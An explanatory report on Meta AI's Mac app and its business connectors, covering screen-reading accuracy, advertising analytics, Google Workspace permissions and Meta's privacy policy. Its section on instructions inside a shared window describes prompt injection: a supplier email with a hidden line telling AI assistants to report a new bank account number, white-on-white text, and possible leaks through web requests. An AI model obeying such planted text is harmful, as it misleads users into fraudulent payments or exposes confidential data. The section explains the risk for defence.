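| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| MVP-32B (best specialised system) | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |

The best general models found ordinary cells and column headings almost every time, but they did worse as the target got smaller. Fable 5 located 90.2% of words but only 70.4% of single characters, and it placed the cursor at an exact spot in the text 64.7% of the time. In the professional programs, icons made up 38% of the examples and 57.3% of the failures, so the models had more trouble working out what icons did than reading labels.

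A low score on such a test doesn't always mean that a model can't read the image. Gemini 3.7 Flash got an official average of 3.1% because it mostly gave positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the instructions specified pixels. Converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%. This error doesn't affect assistants that reply in words.

The spreadsheet results suggest that if Muse Spark is close to the leading models, it will rarely confuse one cell with another, and the shop owner's total is much more likely to be wrong because of the 160 missing rows. Long columns still call for some caution when the model has only the picture. If it read each amount correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of reading all 40 correctly. The exact characters in the accessibility tree are therefore especially useful for sums, where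 one wrong digit makes the total wrong.

### Instructions inside a shared window

A shared window can also contain text that someone wrote to mislead the assistant. In prompt injection, an AI system wrongly treats text in a page, message or file as an instruction from its user. This can happen because the model receives the user's question and the window's contents as one long input. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to obey only the user. But the model still has to interpret the whole input, and the markings don't block access the way a computer stops one program from opening another's files.

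Suppose the shop owner shares an email from a supplier and asks for a summary. The email includes a line telling AI assistants to report that the supplier has changed banks and to give a new account number. If the model follows that instruction, the summary will include the false number in the same helpful tone as the rest.

The line doesn't have to be visible to the owner. White letters on a white background can't be seen in the window or the screenshot, but the accessibility tree will usually still contain them because it records characters whether or not they are visible. An attacker can also put an instruction into an image, where only the screenshot will capture it. Collecting both text and image gives the model a fuller view of the window, but it also lets attackers insert instructions through either one.

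A tool that only reads limits the damage. In the example, the injected line can change the summary, but it can't make the tool open the bank's website and send a payment. The owner would have to do that, which gives them a chance to notice that something is odd. An agent with computer control could act on the instruction before the owner had read anything.

The protection is weaker when the assistant can also fetch private data. Meta AI can search the web and, if the user connects the accounts, read a firm's email and documents. In principle, an injected instruction could lead the model to look up something confidential and include it in a web request that the attacker can see, without any clicking or typing. Meta hasn't explained whether a conversation with a shared window can use those connections at the same time, or what checks apply if it can. Until it does, people who share windows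 containing messages from strangers would be safer using a conversation without access to company accounts, if the app lets them choose.

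## Answers from Facebook, Instagram and advertising data

Through a connector, the assistant can request an Instagram account's statistics directly, so a shop owner who wants advice doesn't have to open them and share the window. The answer also no longer depends on which rows fit on the screen. Fernandez (2026), in *Meta lets small businesses plug their own data into Meta AI*, points out that the data from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's ads is already in Meta's own systems, so connecting it mainly changes how the owner sees it.

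### Measures for unpaid posts

Marketers call unpaid posts "organic". Marketing-Interactive's *Meta AI gets new tools to analyse and optimise ad campaigns* lists five measures the assistant can use to judge them:

- **Reach** is the number of accounts that saw a post at least once. Someone who sees it three times still counts once.
- **Saves** are the times people bookmarked the post to find it again.
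- **Shares** are the times people passed it on, for example in a private message.
- **Comments** are the replies under the post.
- **Profile visits** are the times people opened the account's profile page.

Raw totals favour posts that many people saw, so it often helps to divide them by reach. Say a bakery's photo of a wedding cake reaches 4,000 accounts and gets 60 saves, while its recipe for scones reaches 1,000 and gets 40. The photo has more saves, but 1.5% of the accounts it reached saved it, compared with 4% for the recipe. Meta's sample question about what has "worked best" doesn't specify a measure, and the bakery will get a more useful answer if it specifies one.

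None of the five measures counts sales. A funny video can reach 50,000 people who live too far away to buy bread.

### How Meta arranges advertising data

An advertiser's account has three levels, which are campaigns, ad sets and ads. A campaign has one goal, such as sales or visits to a website. It contains one or more ad sets, each with its own audience and schedule and often its own budget. Each ad set contains ads, and an ad's pictures, video and text are called its "creative". A bakery might run a campaign for birthday cakes with one ad set for parents who live nearby and another for people who have visited its website, and use the same two videos in both.

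According to Marketing-Interactive, the assistant can identify the audiences that are delivering results, find patterns in the best creative, flag ads that may have lost their appeal and suggest changes to the budget. The launch reports don't list the figures it fetches for this. It would need at least some of the following, which Meta also shows in Ads Manager, its tool for running campaigns:

- **Conversions** are actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases.
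- **Cost per result** is the amount spent divided by the number of those actions.
- **Return on ad spend** is the value of the sales divided by the amount spent.
- **Frequency** is the average number of times each person saw an ad. If Meta showed an ad 12,000 times to 3,000 people, its frequency is 4. When frequency rises and clicks fall, people may be tired of the ad.

Meta learns about purchases on an advertiser's website only if the website reports them. Fernandez warns that if nobody has set up this reporting properly, the assistant will give confident answers about traffic and reach, because that is the data the account contains. If the website reports every purchase twice, a cost of $30 per purchase appears as $15, and the assistant has no obvious way to detect the error.

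The connector covers only Meta's own ads. *Meta AI Can Now Analyze Meta Ads, Facebook and Instagram Performance* (Purva, 2026) notes that the Google Workspace link doesn't retrieve Google Ads campaigns. A firm that advertises on both platforms could presumably put its Google Ads results in a spreadsheet for the assistant to read.

### From a question to three slides

In one of Meta's sample requests, which Purva paraphrases, a user asks the assistant to audit the past 90 days of advertising and identify what is and isn't working, what the strongest ad sets have in common and what to change over the next 30 days. The user also asks for a three-slide presentation of the findings for the team.

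The launch reports don't describe the steps in between, but the process is probably similar to other tasks in which a model uses outside software. The model would first turn the request into a query that specifies the account, the dates and the level of detail. For a request made on 24 August, the query would cover 26 May to 23 August. The connector would return the spending and results for each ad set, and probably the ads too, since Social Media Today reports that the guidance refers to actual ads. The model could then rank the ad sets, compare their creative, write recommendations and make the slides.

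The search for common features is the step most likely to go wrong. A feature of the best ads is only interesting if it is less common among the weaker ones, so a good audit has to examine those as well. Suppose four of the bakery's five best ads show someone holding a cake. If 16 of all 20 ads do, four out of five is exactly the share to expect by chance, so the pattern is not a reason to make more of them.

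ContentGrip's *Meta brings conversational AI into campaign analysis* recommends separating what the system observed from what it inferred and what it recommends. This is good advice for anyone who receives the three slides, because observations, inferences and recommendations can look equally certain on a short slide. "This ad set brought 20 purchases" is an observation that the team can check in Ads Manager. "It did well because the video shows a person" is an inference, and the ads may differ in many other ways. "Make three more videos like it" is a recommendation, which also depends on what a video costs.

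The date of the audit also affects the plan. An ice-cream shop that requests one in late August will get a September plan based on its summer sales, so the owner should mention the season in the request. In October, Meta announced that its separate assistant in Ads Manager would take an advertiser's seasonality into account (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*).

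### Whether the assistant can change a campaign

Meta AI appears only to give advice on campaigns. Fernandez found nothing in the August announcement that automates a campaign, and the functions other publications describe are all analysis, reporting or recommendation. If the assistant suggests moving $100 from one ad set to another, the owner still has to make the change in Ads Manager.

The launch reports don't establish whether the connector's permission is technically read-only, so users should check what the consent screen requests.

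Meta lets outside AI agents create and edit ads, ad sets and campaigns through a service described in its *Ads MCP Server*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Advertisers can set rules for these agents, such as letting them read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or creative (Meta, 2026). *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses* (Revell, 2026) reports that Meta's later Muse agent can draft ad campaigns. Muse also connects to ad accounts, but the user has to approve anything it publishes, sends or spends, according to *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations* (Foroudian, 2026).

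Fernandez says the difference matters because an agent with access to the budget can lose money overnight if it misreads a chart, while an assistant that makes the same mistake wastes ten minutes of the owner's attention.

### Two ad sets that cost $300 each

In an example with invented figures, a shop spends $300 on each of two ad sets, A and B. A brings 20 purchases and B brings 12, so a purchase costs $15 in A and $25 in B. The assistant suggests moving B's whole budget to A.

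That would be premature, because the gap could easily be luck. If the two ad sets were equally good, each of the 32 purchases would be as likely to come from one as from the other, and a gap of eight or more purchases would still arise about 22% of the time.

More data would help. If the shop spent $900 on each ad set and the purchases stayed in proportion, A would have 60 and B would have 36. Two equally good ad sets would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

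The risk of a false winner grows with the number of ad sets. If a shop has ten equally good ad sets that average 16 purchases each, the best and worst will typically differ by about 12 purchases through luck alone. Asking what the strongest ad sets have in common can then produce a plausible explanation of random variation.

Cost per purchase also ignores the size of the order:

| Illustration | Ad set A | Ad set B |
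|---|---|---|
| Spending | $300 | $300 |
| Purchases | 20 | 12 |
| Cost per purchase | $15 | $25 |
| Average order | $40 | $80 |
| Total sales | $800 | $960 |
| Sales per dollar spent | $2.67 | $3.20 |

With these orders, B brings in more money even though each purchase costs more. The better choice also depends on the profit per order and how many customers return. TechWyse's *Meta AI Moves Into Campaign Analysis, Putting Ads Decisions in the Chat* similarly points out that the adverts with the lowest cost per enquiry don't necessarily bring the best customers.

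Even if A is better, doubling its budget may not double its purchases. Meta's delivery system first shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond, so the extra money may go to reaching less interested people or showing the ad again to those who have already seen it. The shop could move $50 or $100 to A and watch the cost per purchase as A's budget rises.

Another option is an A/B test, in which Meta randomly assigns people to one of the two versions. In an ordinary campaign, the system may show A and B to different kinds of people, so the result reflects both the ads and the audiences. Random assignment makes the audiences comparable, although a small test can still show a difference by chance.

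### Attribution and holdout tests

All these figures depend on attribution, the rules for deciding which purchases count as results of an ad. A typical rule counts a purchase if the customer clicked on the ad within a set number of days before buying. Platforms may also count purchases by people who saw the ad without clicking.

The rules can change the totals even when customers behave the same way. According to Salesforce's *Meta Ads for MI Connector*, Meta now counts only link clicks as "click-through" and counts purchases that follow a like, share or comment as "engaged-through" conversions. If such a change happens during the 90 days of an audit, click-through purchases may seem to fall only because Meta has moved some of them to another category. The assistant would need to know about the change to avoid blaming the ads.

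A bigger problem is that attribution doesn't establish that the ad caused the purchase. If a customer who orders bread from the same bakery every Friday clicks on its ad on Thursday, the dashboard counts her next order as a result of the ad, even though she would have placed it anyway.

This can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A targets people who recently visited the shop's website, and 14 of its 20 buyers would have ordered without the ad. B targets strangers, and only two of its 12 buyers would have ordered anyway. The dashboard still shows a cost per purchase of $15 for A and $25 for B, but A's six extra purchases cost $50 each and B's ten cost $30 each.

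A holdout test measures these extra purchases. The platform withholds the ads from a randomly selected part of the audience, then compares how many people in each group buy something. Random selection should give both groups about the same share of Friday regulars, so a large enough difference in purchases is good evidence of the ads' effect. Meta calls its version a conversion lift study, and its Ads MCP Server lets outside agents set one up.

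Suppose, again with invented figures, that a larger retailer divides 100,000 people into two equal groups and spends $6,000 on ads for one of them. That group makes 600 purchases and the other makes 450, so the ads produced about 150 extra purchases, at $40 of ad spending each. The dashboard might credit the ads with 400 purchases, or $15 each. Both figures can be correct, because the dashboard counts buyers who had some contact with an ad, while the comparison between groups estimates how many bought because of it.

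The dashboard alone isn't enough to calculate the second figure, because it doesn't show what the same customers would have done without the ads. Even a better model can only recommend the test or estimate the figure from earlier tests.

The businesses Meta is addressing are often too small for a conclusive test. If the retailer's groups were a tenth of the size, they would make 60 and 45 purchases, and a gap that large would arise about one time in six even if the ads did nothing. A small shop would have to run the test for longer or accept a rough answer.

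### Comparing a business with similar brands

The assistant can also compare a firm's unpaid posts with those of other brands. In Meta's example, as Purva describes it, a business asks whether it is ahead of or behind five relevant brands in its industry, what may explain the difference and what it should change.

The comparison uses public posts and public signs of engagement, according to Marketing-Interactive. The assistant can compare, for example, visible comments, the subjects of posts and how often each brand publishes. It can't compare saves or profile visits, because a bakery can see its own but not a competitor's. It also can't tell from public information whether a rival's posts bring in more customers, and the rival may have paid to promote the posts that look most popular.

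The result can depend on which brands are compared. Suppose a bakery has 800 followers and gets 16 comments on a typical post, while a national chain has 80,000 followers and gets 400. The chain gets 25 times as many comments in total, but the bakery gets four times as many per follower (2% against 0.5%). Neither figure gives a fair comparison, because small accounts often have more loyal followers. It would be better to compare the bakery with five others in the neighbourhood, which the user can name in the request instead of letting the assistant choose.

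EMARKETER's *Meta AI integrations give SMB advertisers a shortcut from insights to execution* warns that the benchmarks may make the analysis too general. It advises marketers to check the assistant's findings against their own earlier campaigns. Those campaigns are often a better standard than the benchmarks because the product, prices and location are mostly the same.

EMARKETER also tells marketers to examine Meta's recommendations carefully so that their campaigns don't end up looking like those of other brands using the same system. This could easily happen, because the assistant will draw on many of the same posts each time a similar brand asks what works. If six bakeries ask, all six may be told to film someone cutting a cake, and the sixth video probably won't stand out. EMARKETER's warning is a prediction, and it doesn't offer data showing that campaigns have become more alike.

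Averages across all advertisers are even less useful as a target. PPC Land (2026) reports Meta's claim that ads returned an average of $4.13 per dollar across more than a million campaigns, and notes that the average covers very different industries and objectives. If the figure means sales, as such figures usually do, a shop that matched the average but kept 20 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for its goods would lose money, getting back 83 cents for every dollar of advertising.

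### Advice from the company that sells the ads

Meta makes its money from advertising, and its assistant now advises customers on buying ads. Search Engine Land's *Meta AI can now analyze and optimize Meta Ads campaigns* considers the reliability of this advice a bigger question than the time it saves. TechWyse notes that Meta already runs the auction that decides which ads people see, the system that delivers them and much of the measurement. The assistant now also interprets the results. Satish M (2026), in *Meta One and Paid AI Advisors*, argues that a platform's AI advisor "works for the platform first".

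Bad advice would also hurt Meta's business, because a bakery that loses money on ads will eventually stop buying them, while one that does well may spend more for years. EMARKETER thinks the tools are meant to help small firms that lack the knowledge and staff to spend on ads, or to spend efficiently.

This defence is strongest when the question is how to divide a fixed budget. In the example of the two ad sets, Meta receives $600 whether the shop favours A or B, so it has little reason to prefer the wrong one. The defence is much weaker when the best advice is to spend less. If a holdout test showed that most buyers would have bought without the ads, the shop might do better to cut its budget to $300 and put the rest into a mailing list. Meta would lose $300 in revenue, and the connected ad data wouldn't show what the mailing list could achieve.

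The defence also depends on advertisers recognising bad results. Many small firms judge their ads mainly by Meta's dashboard, which can make an ad look profitable by counting people who would have bought anyway. Those firms may keep spending on ads that don't work. TechWyse is right that independent measurement becomes more important when a recommendation affects spending. A small shop can simply compare total sales in its own accounts before and after a change, though a holiday or bad weather can distort the comparison.

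None of these critics gives an example in which the assistant recommended a higher budget against the advertiser's interest. Some also have their own commercial interests. TechWyse and Fernandez's agency sell advertising services, and Fernandez says that a free assistant competes with the routine reports that small agencies charge for. Purva's article appears on the blog of Vaizle, which sells a tool for analysing marketing data from several platforms. Meta does have a conflict of interest, but it is not known how much this affects the assistant's advice.

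Evidence about the quality of the advice is thin as well. Fernandez notes that Meta published no accuracy figures at launch. Search Engine Land, TechWyse and EMARKETER describe the features and raise concerns, but they don't report testing the assistant on an actual account. Meta says early testers found the recommendations actionable because they drew on the testers' own content, performance and audience data, according to Marketing-Interactive. That may well be true, but a recommendation can be specific and easy to follow and still be wrong. (The 12% reduction in cost per result that EMARKETER cites from Meta concerns the separate assistant in Ads Manager.)

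A convincing test would randomly assign half of a large group of advertisers to follow the assistant's recommendations while the others continued as before. Researchers would then compare the two groups' profits using the firms' own accounts, including those of firms the assistant had advised to spend less.

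## Google Workspace, generated files and recurring reports

Meta's advertising data doesn't show what a product cost to make, and it often omits returns. Many small firms keep those figures in a spreadsheet, and the Google Workspace connector lets Meta AI read it in the same conversation as the ad results. Marketing-Interactive and iClarified both say the connector covers Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Slides.

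Axios also mentioned calendars, but it was probably describing a connection that already existed. PYMNTS's *Meta Wants AI to Become Every Employee’s Coworker* reported in July that Meta AI could connect to a user's email and calendar, and the daily briefing Meta introduced that month depends on the calendar. According to Meta's separate instructions for linking Google and Outlook calendars, written for owners of its glasses, the link applies to the whole Meta AI account, so a calendar linked on the phone should work on the Mac too. Someone who disconnects Gmail and Docs may therefore still have a calendar connected.

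### The consent screen, the scopes and the token

The connection almost certainly uses OAuth, the standard method for giving an outside app access to a Google account. The user picks the service in Meta AI's settings and signs in on a page that belongs to Google, so Meta never receives the password. Google then shows a consent screen with the app's name and the permissions it wants. Each permission corresponds to a scope, which defines what data the app can reach and what it can do there. These are some of the scopes Google offers for Gmail and for Drive, the storage service that holds Docs, Sheets and Slides files:

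| Scope | What an app can do with it |
|---|---|
| Gmail, read-only | Read every message and attachment, but not send or delete any |
| Gmail, modify | Read messages, write new ones and send them |
| Drive, read-only | Open and download every file the user can open |
| Drive, per file | Read and change only the files that the user picks or the app created |

Meta doesn't appear to have published the Google scopes it requests. xAI, by contrast, lists Google scopes that its Grok assistant may request and the function that needs each one. Meta's users have to rely on the consent screen, where they can check whether the app requests access to all Drive files or only chosen ones.

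Google requires apps to request only the permissions their features need, and to explain the request immediately before the user consents. It classes a permission, or scope, as "restricted" if the scope lets an app read mail, or open Drive files that the user hasn't chosen one by one. Apps with restricted scopes must follow a security assessment programme. These rules offer some protection against careless developers, but they don't make a broad permission narrower. Gmail has no equivalent of Drive's per-file scope, so an app that can read one customer's complaint can generally read the whole mailbox.

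Once the user approves, Google issues two tokens, which Meta's servers store. The servers send the access token with every request for data, and it usually expires after about an hour. The refresh token lets Meta get a new access token without asking the user again. This keeps the connection open for months, so an assistant can read a spreadsheet while the user is asleep. Google requires developers to encrypt stored tokens because a thief who had them could read the same mail and files.

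### Who can connect, and how to disconnect

Meta doesn't seem to have explained why the Workspace connector requires a professional account. The most likely reason is commercial, since Meta released the connector with tools for business statistics, which personal accounts lack, and the requirement helps limit it to the business users it is meant for. The requirement adds little security, because anyone can switch an Instagram account to a professional one for free without proving that they run a business.

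A firm's Google administrator can be a more serious obstacle. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that Google Workspace checks whether the app is trusted or approved for the scopes it requests, and may return an error if it isn't. Meta AI presumably faces the same check. In a firm of three people, the administrator may be whoever set up the email years ago, and Fernandez advises finding out who that is before anyone connects anything.

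The connection doesn't include Google Ads, even if the firm uses the same Google login for both, because Google Ads has its own scope.

Users can end the connection through Meta or Google. Meta's instructions for calendars point to a Disconnect button under App connections in Settings, and the Workspace connector probably has one in the same place. Users can also remove the connection from the list of third-party connections in their Google account, a method that OpusClip, a video-editing service, describes for its own customers. This method is more dependable because Google then refuses the tokens. Fernandez suggests testing the procedure, and an easy way is to ask the assistant about an email that arrived after the disconnection.

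Disconnecting Google Workspace stops new access, but copies of the data may remain. In *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses*, Meta promises that Meta AI will remove the data associated with a disconnected app. But that page covers services such as music and fitness apps, and no similar promise for Gmail or Docs has turned up. A slide deck the assistant has already made from the firm's files will probably remain too.

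### Matching a month of ads with an order sheet

Suppose a pottery shop ran separate ad campaigns for mugs and vases in August, each with its own discount code. Its Google Sheet lists each order's date, code, price, any refund and the cost of making and shipping the item. The owner asks Meta AI to match August's ad spending with the orders for each code and put the result in a new spreadsheet.

The codes are necessary because Meta gives advertisers totals and not the names of buyers, so the assistant can't match individual orders with individual people. It has to request the spending for each campaign through one connector, read the sheet through the other, add up the orders for each code and put the two sets of totals side by side. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

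| August | Mugs | Vases |
|---|---|---|
| Ad spending | $400 | $600 |
| Orders with the code | 40 | 30 |
| Sales | $1,600 | $2,700 |
| Sales per dollar of advertising | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Making and shipping | $800 | $1,300 |
| Refunds | $80 | $900 |
| Left after advertising | $320 | −$100 |

The vases bring in more sales per dollar of advertising, but the order sheet shows that a third of those sales were refunded, because vases often arrive broken, and that the campaign lost money. The ad data alone would favour the vases, which is the best argument for connecting Workspace. Search Engine Land points out that advertisers still have to decide whether the assistant's suggestions suit their profitability, and the assistant can't help much with that if it has only the ad data.

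The calculation is simple, but the sources may not match. Refunds are the most dangerous problem because they arrive late. If the owner makes the same request on 1 September, before any of the broken vases have been returned, the vases will appear to have made a profit of $800. The shop might then spend more on the campaign that is losing money.

If the ad account uses US dollars and the sheet lists Canadian dollars without a symbol, the assistant may subtract one from the other without converting, and the result would show no sign of the error. At an exchange rate of 0.72, the $320 left from the mugs would be about $118.

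Dates cause smaller errors. When a customer in New York orders at 1 a.m. on 1 September, it is still 31 August in an ad account set to Los Angeles time. Meta's reporting can also count a purchase on the day the customer saw the ad instead of the day they paid. In a sheet that different people fill in, 8/9 may mean 8 September in one row and 9 August in the next.

The codes are imperfect, since some customers forget to enter them and some regulars find them without seeing the ad. The owner can catch many of the other mistakes by asking the assistant for the number of rows it used, the first and last dates, the currency and the total sales, then comparing these with the sheet, because they are much easier to check than a plausible profit figure.

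### Decks, documents and spreadsheets

The August announcement, quoted by Hutchinson, promises "decks, docs, and spreadsheets" that draw on the firm's information and the web. Users can tell the assistant to change the focus or cut a section while it is working, as Meta (2026) explained in its July post on new features.

Fernandez found no details of export formats or limits. It is also unclear from the launch reports whether a generated spreadsheet contains working formulas or only finished numbers. With formulas, the pottery shop could enter a late refund and see the profit change instead of having to ask for a new file.

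The reports also don't establish whether the assistant can edit a firm's existing Google files. They describe only new files, which are safer than edits for a firm that has no backup of its only order sheet. Manus, an AI agent whose website describes it as part of Meta, announced in March that its own Workspace connector could make precise changes inside Docs, Sheets and Slides.

A generated file can also spread information further than its owner intends. If the assistant quotes a customer's angry email to explain the refunds, everyone who receives the deck can read the quote. Slides that mix company figures with facts from the web also need checking, because readers may mistake an industry estimate for the firm's own result.

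EMARKETER advises firms to organise their files so that staff can find the decks and spreadsheets the assistant makes. Fernandez also recommends keeping an exported copy of everything. Otherwise, a firm that comes to rely on the reports might eventually have to pay for Meta One to keep following its advertising results.

### A report every Monday

Unlike a reminder, which only has to deliver a message such as "order more clay" at the right time, a recurring task runs a request again with new data. Meta's sample prompt is for a Monday report on the last month of Instagram posts.

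The prompt is convenient, but it isn't ideal for noticing changes. If "the last month" means 30 days, each report shares 23 of them with the previous one. If saves held steady and then fell by half in the latest week, the monthly total would drop by only about 12%. The prompt also puts new posts at a disadvantage, because a post from Sunday has had one day to collect saves, while a post from three weeks earlier has had 22. It would be more useful to compare last week with the week before and judge each post by its first three days.

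Meta hasn't specified where these tasks run. They almost certainly run on its servers, since the same feature exists on the website and in the phone app, and the data comes from online accounts. So the Mac can probably be asleep or switched off on Monday morning, but a scheduled task can't rely on anything that exists only on the Mac. If an order sheet is saved on the desktop, the owner would have to move it to Google Sheets or attach it by hand each week.

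Meta doesn't explain in its announcements what the assistant does when a source is missing. The connection can break, for example, when an administrator blocks the app or when the user changes their password, because Google then cancels refresh tokens that include Gmail access. The assistant might report an error, leave out the missing part or reuse older figures. An on-time report with last month's refunds would be worse than no report, because the owner would have no reason to doubt it.

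Some failures don't produce an error. If the pottery shop starts a new tab in its order sheet each month, a task the owner set up in August may keep reading the August tab. The owner can reduce the risk by telling the model to list every source with its most recent date, and to stop if one is unavailable. The model may not always follow this instruction, so it's still worth checking the original sheet occasionally.

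UC Today's *Meta Pushes Its AI Assistant Beyond Chat With Automated Tasks* (2026) argued in July that adoption would depend on how clearly Meta showed which data a task uses, which actions need approval and how users can withdraw permissions. Showing which data a task uses became more important with the August launch, because a recurring Monday report can now draw on a company's email.

### What a small firm exposes

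Only the person connecting a company mailbox sees the consent screen, though the mailbox contains messages from hundreds of others. Fernandez mentions supplier negotiations, customer complaints, contracts, staff documents and the accountant's spreadsheets. The mailbox may also contain job applications and an employee's reasons for needing sick leave. None of these people agreed to let Meta's assistant read what they wrote, and most will never know it can.

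Broad Drive access normally includes files that other people have shared with the account, so a designer who connects Workspace could give Meta AI access to a client's unreleased product photos. Fernandez advises firms to check whether client contracts or confidentiality agreements restrict where such material can go. He expects most owners to make the decision "in about four seconds, on a phone", which is a believable guess.

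The exposure matters even if the assistant doesn't open every file, because the permission determines what it could retrieve in response to a badly worded question or an instruction that a stranger hides in an email. Axios also warns that Meta's privacy policy allows the company to use data from business Google accounts for AI training and ad targeting, although Google's rules for connected apps forbid both in most cases.

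A firm can avoid most of this exposure. The Workspace connection is optional, and the assistant can analyse Instagram posts and Meta ads without it. To ask an occasional question about a document, the owner can attach just that file or share its window. A firm that wants regular reports could try connecting a separate Google account that has an empty mailbox and can open only the necessary sheets. It would probably have to pay for another Workspace user, unless Meta accepts ordinary Gmail accounts, which is unclear from the reports.

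The pottery shop's request needs even less. The owner can make a copy of the order sheet that keeps the date, code, price, refund and cost but leaves out the customers' names, addresses and emails. The assistant would produce the same table from it.

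## What Meta may do with the data

Any data a firm gives the assistant falls under Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on 16 December 2025 and also covers Facebook and Instagram. Meta wrote the policy eight months before the Mac app came out, and it doesn't mention shared windows or Google Workspace files. No separate privacy terms for the app have turned up, so users must work out which of Meta's general categories apply to each kind of data.

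The most important category is "Interactions with AI at Meta". According to ConductAtlas's copy of the policy and its explanatory notes, this includes prompts and any media in them, the assistant's responses, and the user's feedback. Meta may use these interactions to develop its AI and to personalise ads. It sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps them, and decides case by case how long it needs them.

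This is how the policy, Meta's help pages and Google's rules apply to the Mac app:

| Data | Storage | Training | Advertising | What the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Yes, in the chat history | Yes | Yes, in most countries | Training, in some regions |
| Shared windows | Not stated, but probably as for chats | Probably as for chats | Probably as for chats | Sharing the window |
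| Dictation into other programs | Not stated for the Mac | Unclear | Allowed for voice content in general | Using the feature |
| Facebook and Instagram statistics | Yes, Meta already has them | Yes, if they appear in a chat | Yes, if they appear in a chat | The connector, but not Meta's own storage |
| Google Workspace files | Not stated | Forbidden by Google, with one exception | Forbidden by Google | The connector |

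### Chats and training

MacRumors advised creators and businesses to be cautious because Meta trains its models on people's interactions with its AI. The advice is sound, because Meta confirms on its Meta AI help page that it uses these interactions to improve its AI.

Meta also says that it cleans its training data extensively, which may include removing duplicates and de-identifying some of the material. De-identification protects people better than it protects businesses. If a pottery shop asks for help with the glaze recipe for its best-selling vase, deleting the owner's name still leaves the recipe in the data.

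Meta says its staff also review some information manually. When the assistant can't answer a question, Meta shares the user's messages and general information, such as their region, with "select partners". This sharing may trouble a firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement more than training does, because another company receives the actual messages.

Users can delete their chats, but this doesn't undo what a model has already learned from them. In places such as the EU and the UK, where privacy law gives people a right to object, Meta has a form for refusing the use of their data in training. Meta says on the form that an objection covers a person's public information and AI interactions across all accounts linked in the same Accounts Centre. It doesn't stop Meta from using what others post publicly about that person. Users in the United States have fewer options. Briceño (2025)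 reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Google and LinkedIn let people opt out of their AI features, while Meta offered no way to decline its own.

### Chats and advertising

Meta was already collecting conversations with its AI before December 2025, as Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* points out. The new policy also let it use them to target ads. Meta planned to notify users in its products and by email, according to *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025), and said it wouldn't use conversations from before 16 December. This cutoff doesn't exclude any chats in the Mac app, since they all took place later.

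If the owner of the pottery shop asks Meta AI whether to replace an old kiln, Instagram may start showing her ads for kilns. The kiln makers don't need to see the conversation, because they tell Meta what audience they want and Meta finds it.

Meta doesn't use information with "special protections" to show ads, which includes information about health, religion, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership. These protections are for private individuals and don't cover a firm's prices, suppliers or expansion plans.

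Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the change "for the time being". Its help page doesn't list the excluded regions and says only that the use of AI interactions for ads depends on where the user is. The exclusion doesn't cover training, so a café in Berlin would still have to object to that separately.

Elsewhere, 9to5Mac reported, the only way to opt out is to stop using Meta's AI products. Proton, which sells privacy services, says ad preferences can reduce personalisation but don't fully stop it. It has also become harder to find out what influences an ad. Open Terms Archive compared the old and new policies in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* and found that Meta had removed the details of the information it uses to choose ads.

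### Shared windows and dictated speech

Apple's *Mac User Guide* refers users to the developer's terms for what happens to a window after an app captures it. The text and screenshot almost certainly count as part of a prompt under Meta's terms, since Meta's definition includes media and "other information" that people send to its AI. The policy therefore appears to let Meta train on a shared window and use it for ads. Meta hasn't said whether it keeps the screenshot after answering, and the launch reports don't mention a setting that excludes shared windows from training.

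Meta says it also collects information that users give AI at Meta about other people. This would include a customer's name and address in a complaint that a shop owner shares to get help with a reply.

The rules for dictation are less clear. Dictating an email into Mail isn't a chat, since the assistant doesn't answer, so Meta might treat the email as content from one of its "voice-enabled features" instead. Meta lists such content among the data it uses to personalise ads and improve its products, but not among the data it uses to develop its AI. However, "improving products" could arguably include improving a speech model. The recording may also include background sound. In an example about its smart glasses, Meta says it collects background sound along with a voice command.

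When people dictate text on a Quest headset, Meta deletes both the recording and the transcript once it has finished transcribing. If they talk to Meta AI instead, Meta stores the transcripts by default and uses them for training, while storing the audio is optional. The Mac app may work the same way, but Meta hasn't promised that it does.

### Facebook and Instagram statistics

Meta has an Instagram account's figures anyway, so the connector mainly gives it the owner's questions about them. Meta could already see that the pottery shop's posts about vases do badly, but the question "should we stop selling vases by Christmas?" also shows that the owner is thinking of dropping them.

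Meta lists the assistant's responses among its training data, but not account statistics. It could therefore train on an answer that quotes the shop's reach or advertising costs. The list also includes public posts, whether or not the owner uses the connector. Owners who refuse the connector keep the statistics out of their chats, but Meta still has the statistics and can use them for its other services.

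### Workspace files and Google's rules

Axios warned about business Google accounts because it reads Meta's privacy policy as allowing Meta to use any data people share with it for training and ads. The Next Web repeated this and credited Axios, so its article is not independent confirmation. The reading is reasonable as an account of Meta's policy alone, because the policy's categories are broad and Meta makes no visible exception for connected accounts.

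But Google has its own rules for companies that receive Workspace data through its connections, and Meta has to follow them to keep its access. Google prohibits "using user data for serving ads, including retargeting, personalized or interest-based advertising". It also prohibits using the data to "create, train, or improve a machine learning or artificial intelligence model", except for a model personalised for that specific user. Meta could therefore use the pottery shop's email to adapt an assistant to the shop, but not to train Muse Spark for everyone.

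Google also restricts who can read the data. Meta's staff may read a file only if the user has agreed to it for that file, or if they need to for security or legal reasons. They may also work with data that Meta has combined and anonymised. Meta's own policy allows much broader manual review.

Meta's policy allows uses of data that Google's rules prohibit, but Meta can comply with both because its policy doesn't commit it to those uses. Google's prohibitions should therefore prevail for the files and messages that the connector fetches, and Axios's conclusion is probably wrong for that data. This assumes that Meta follows Google's rules, which an ordinary user can't check. Google can restrict or remove a developer's access if it finds a violation.

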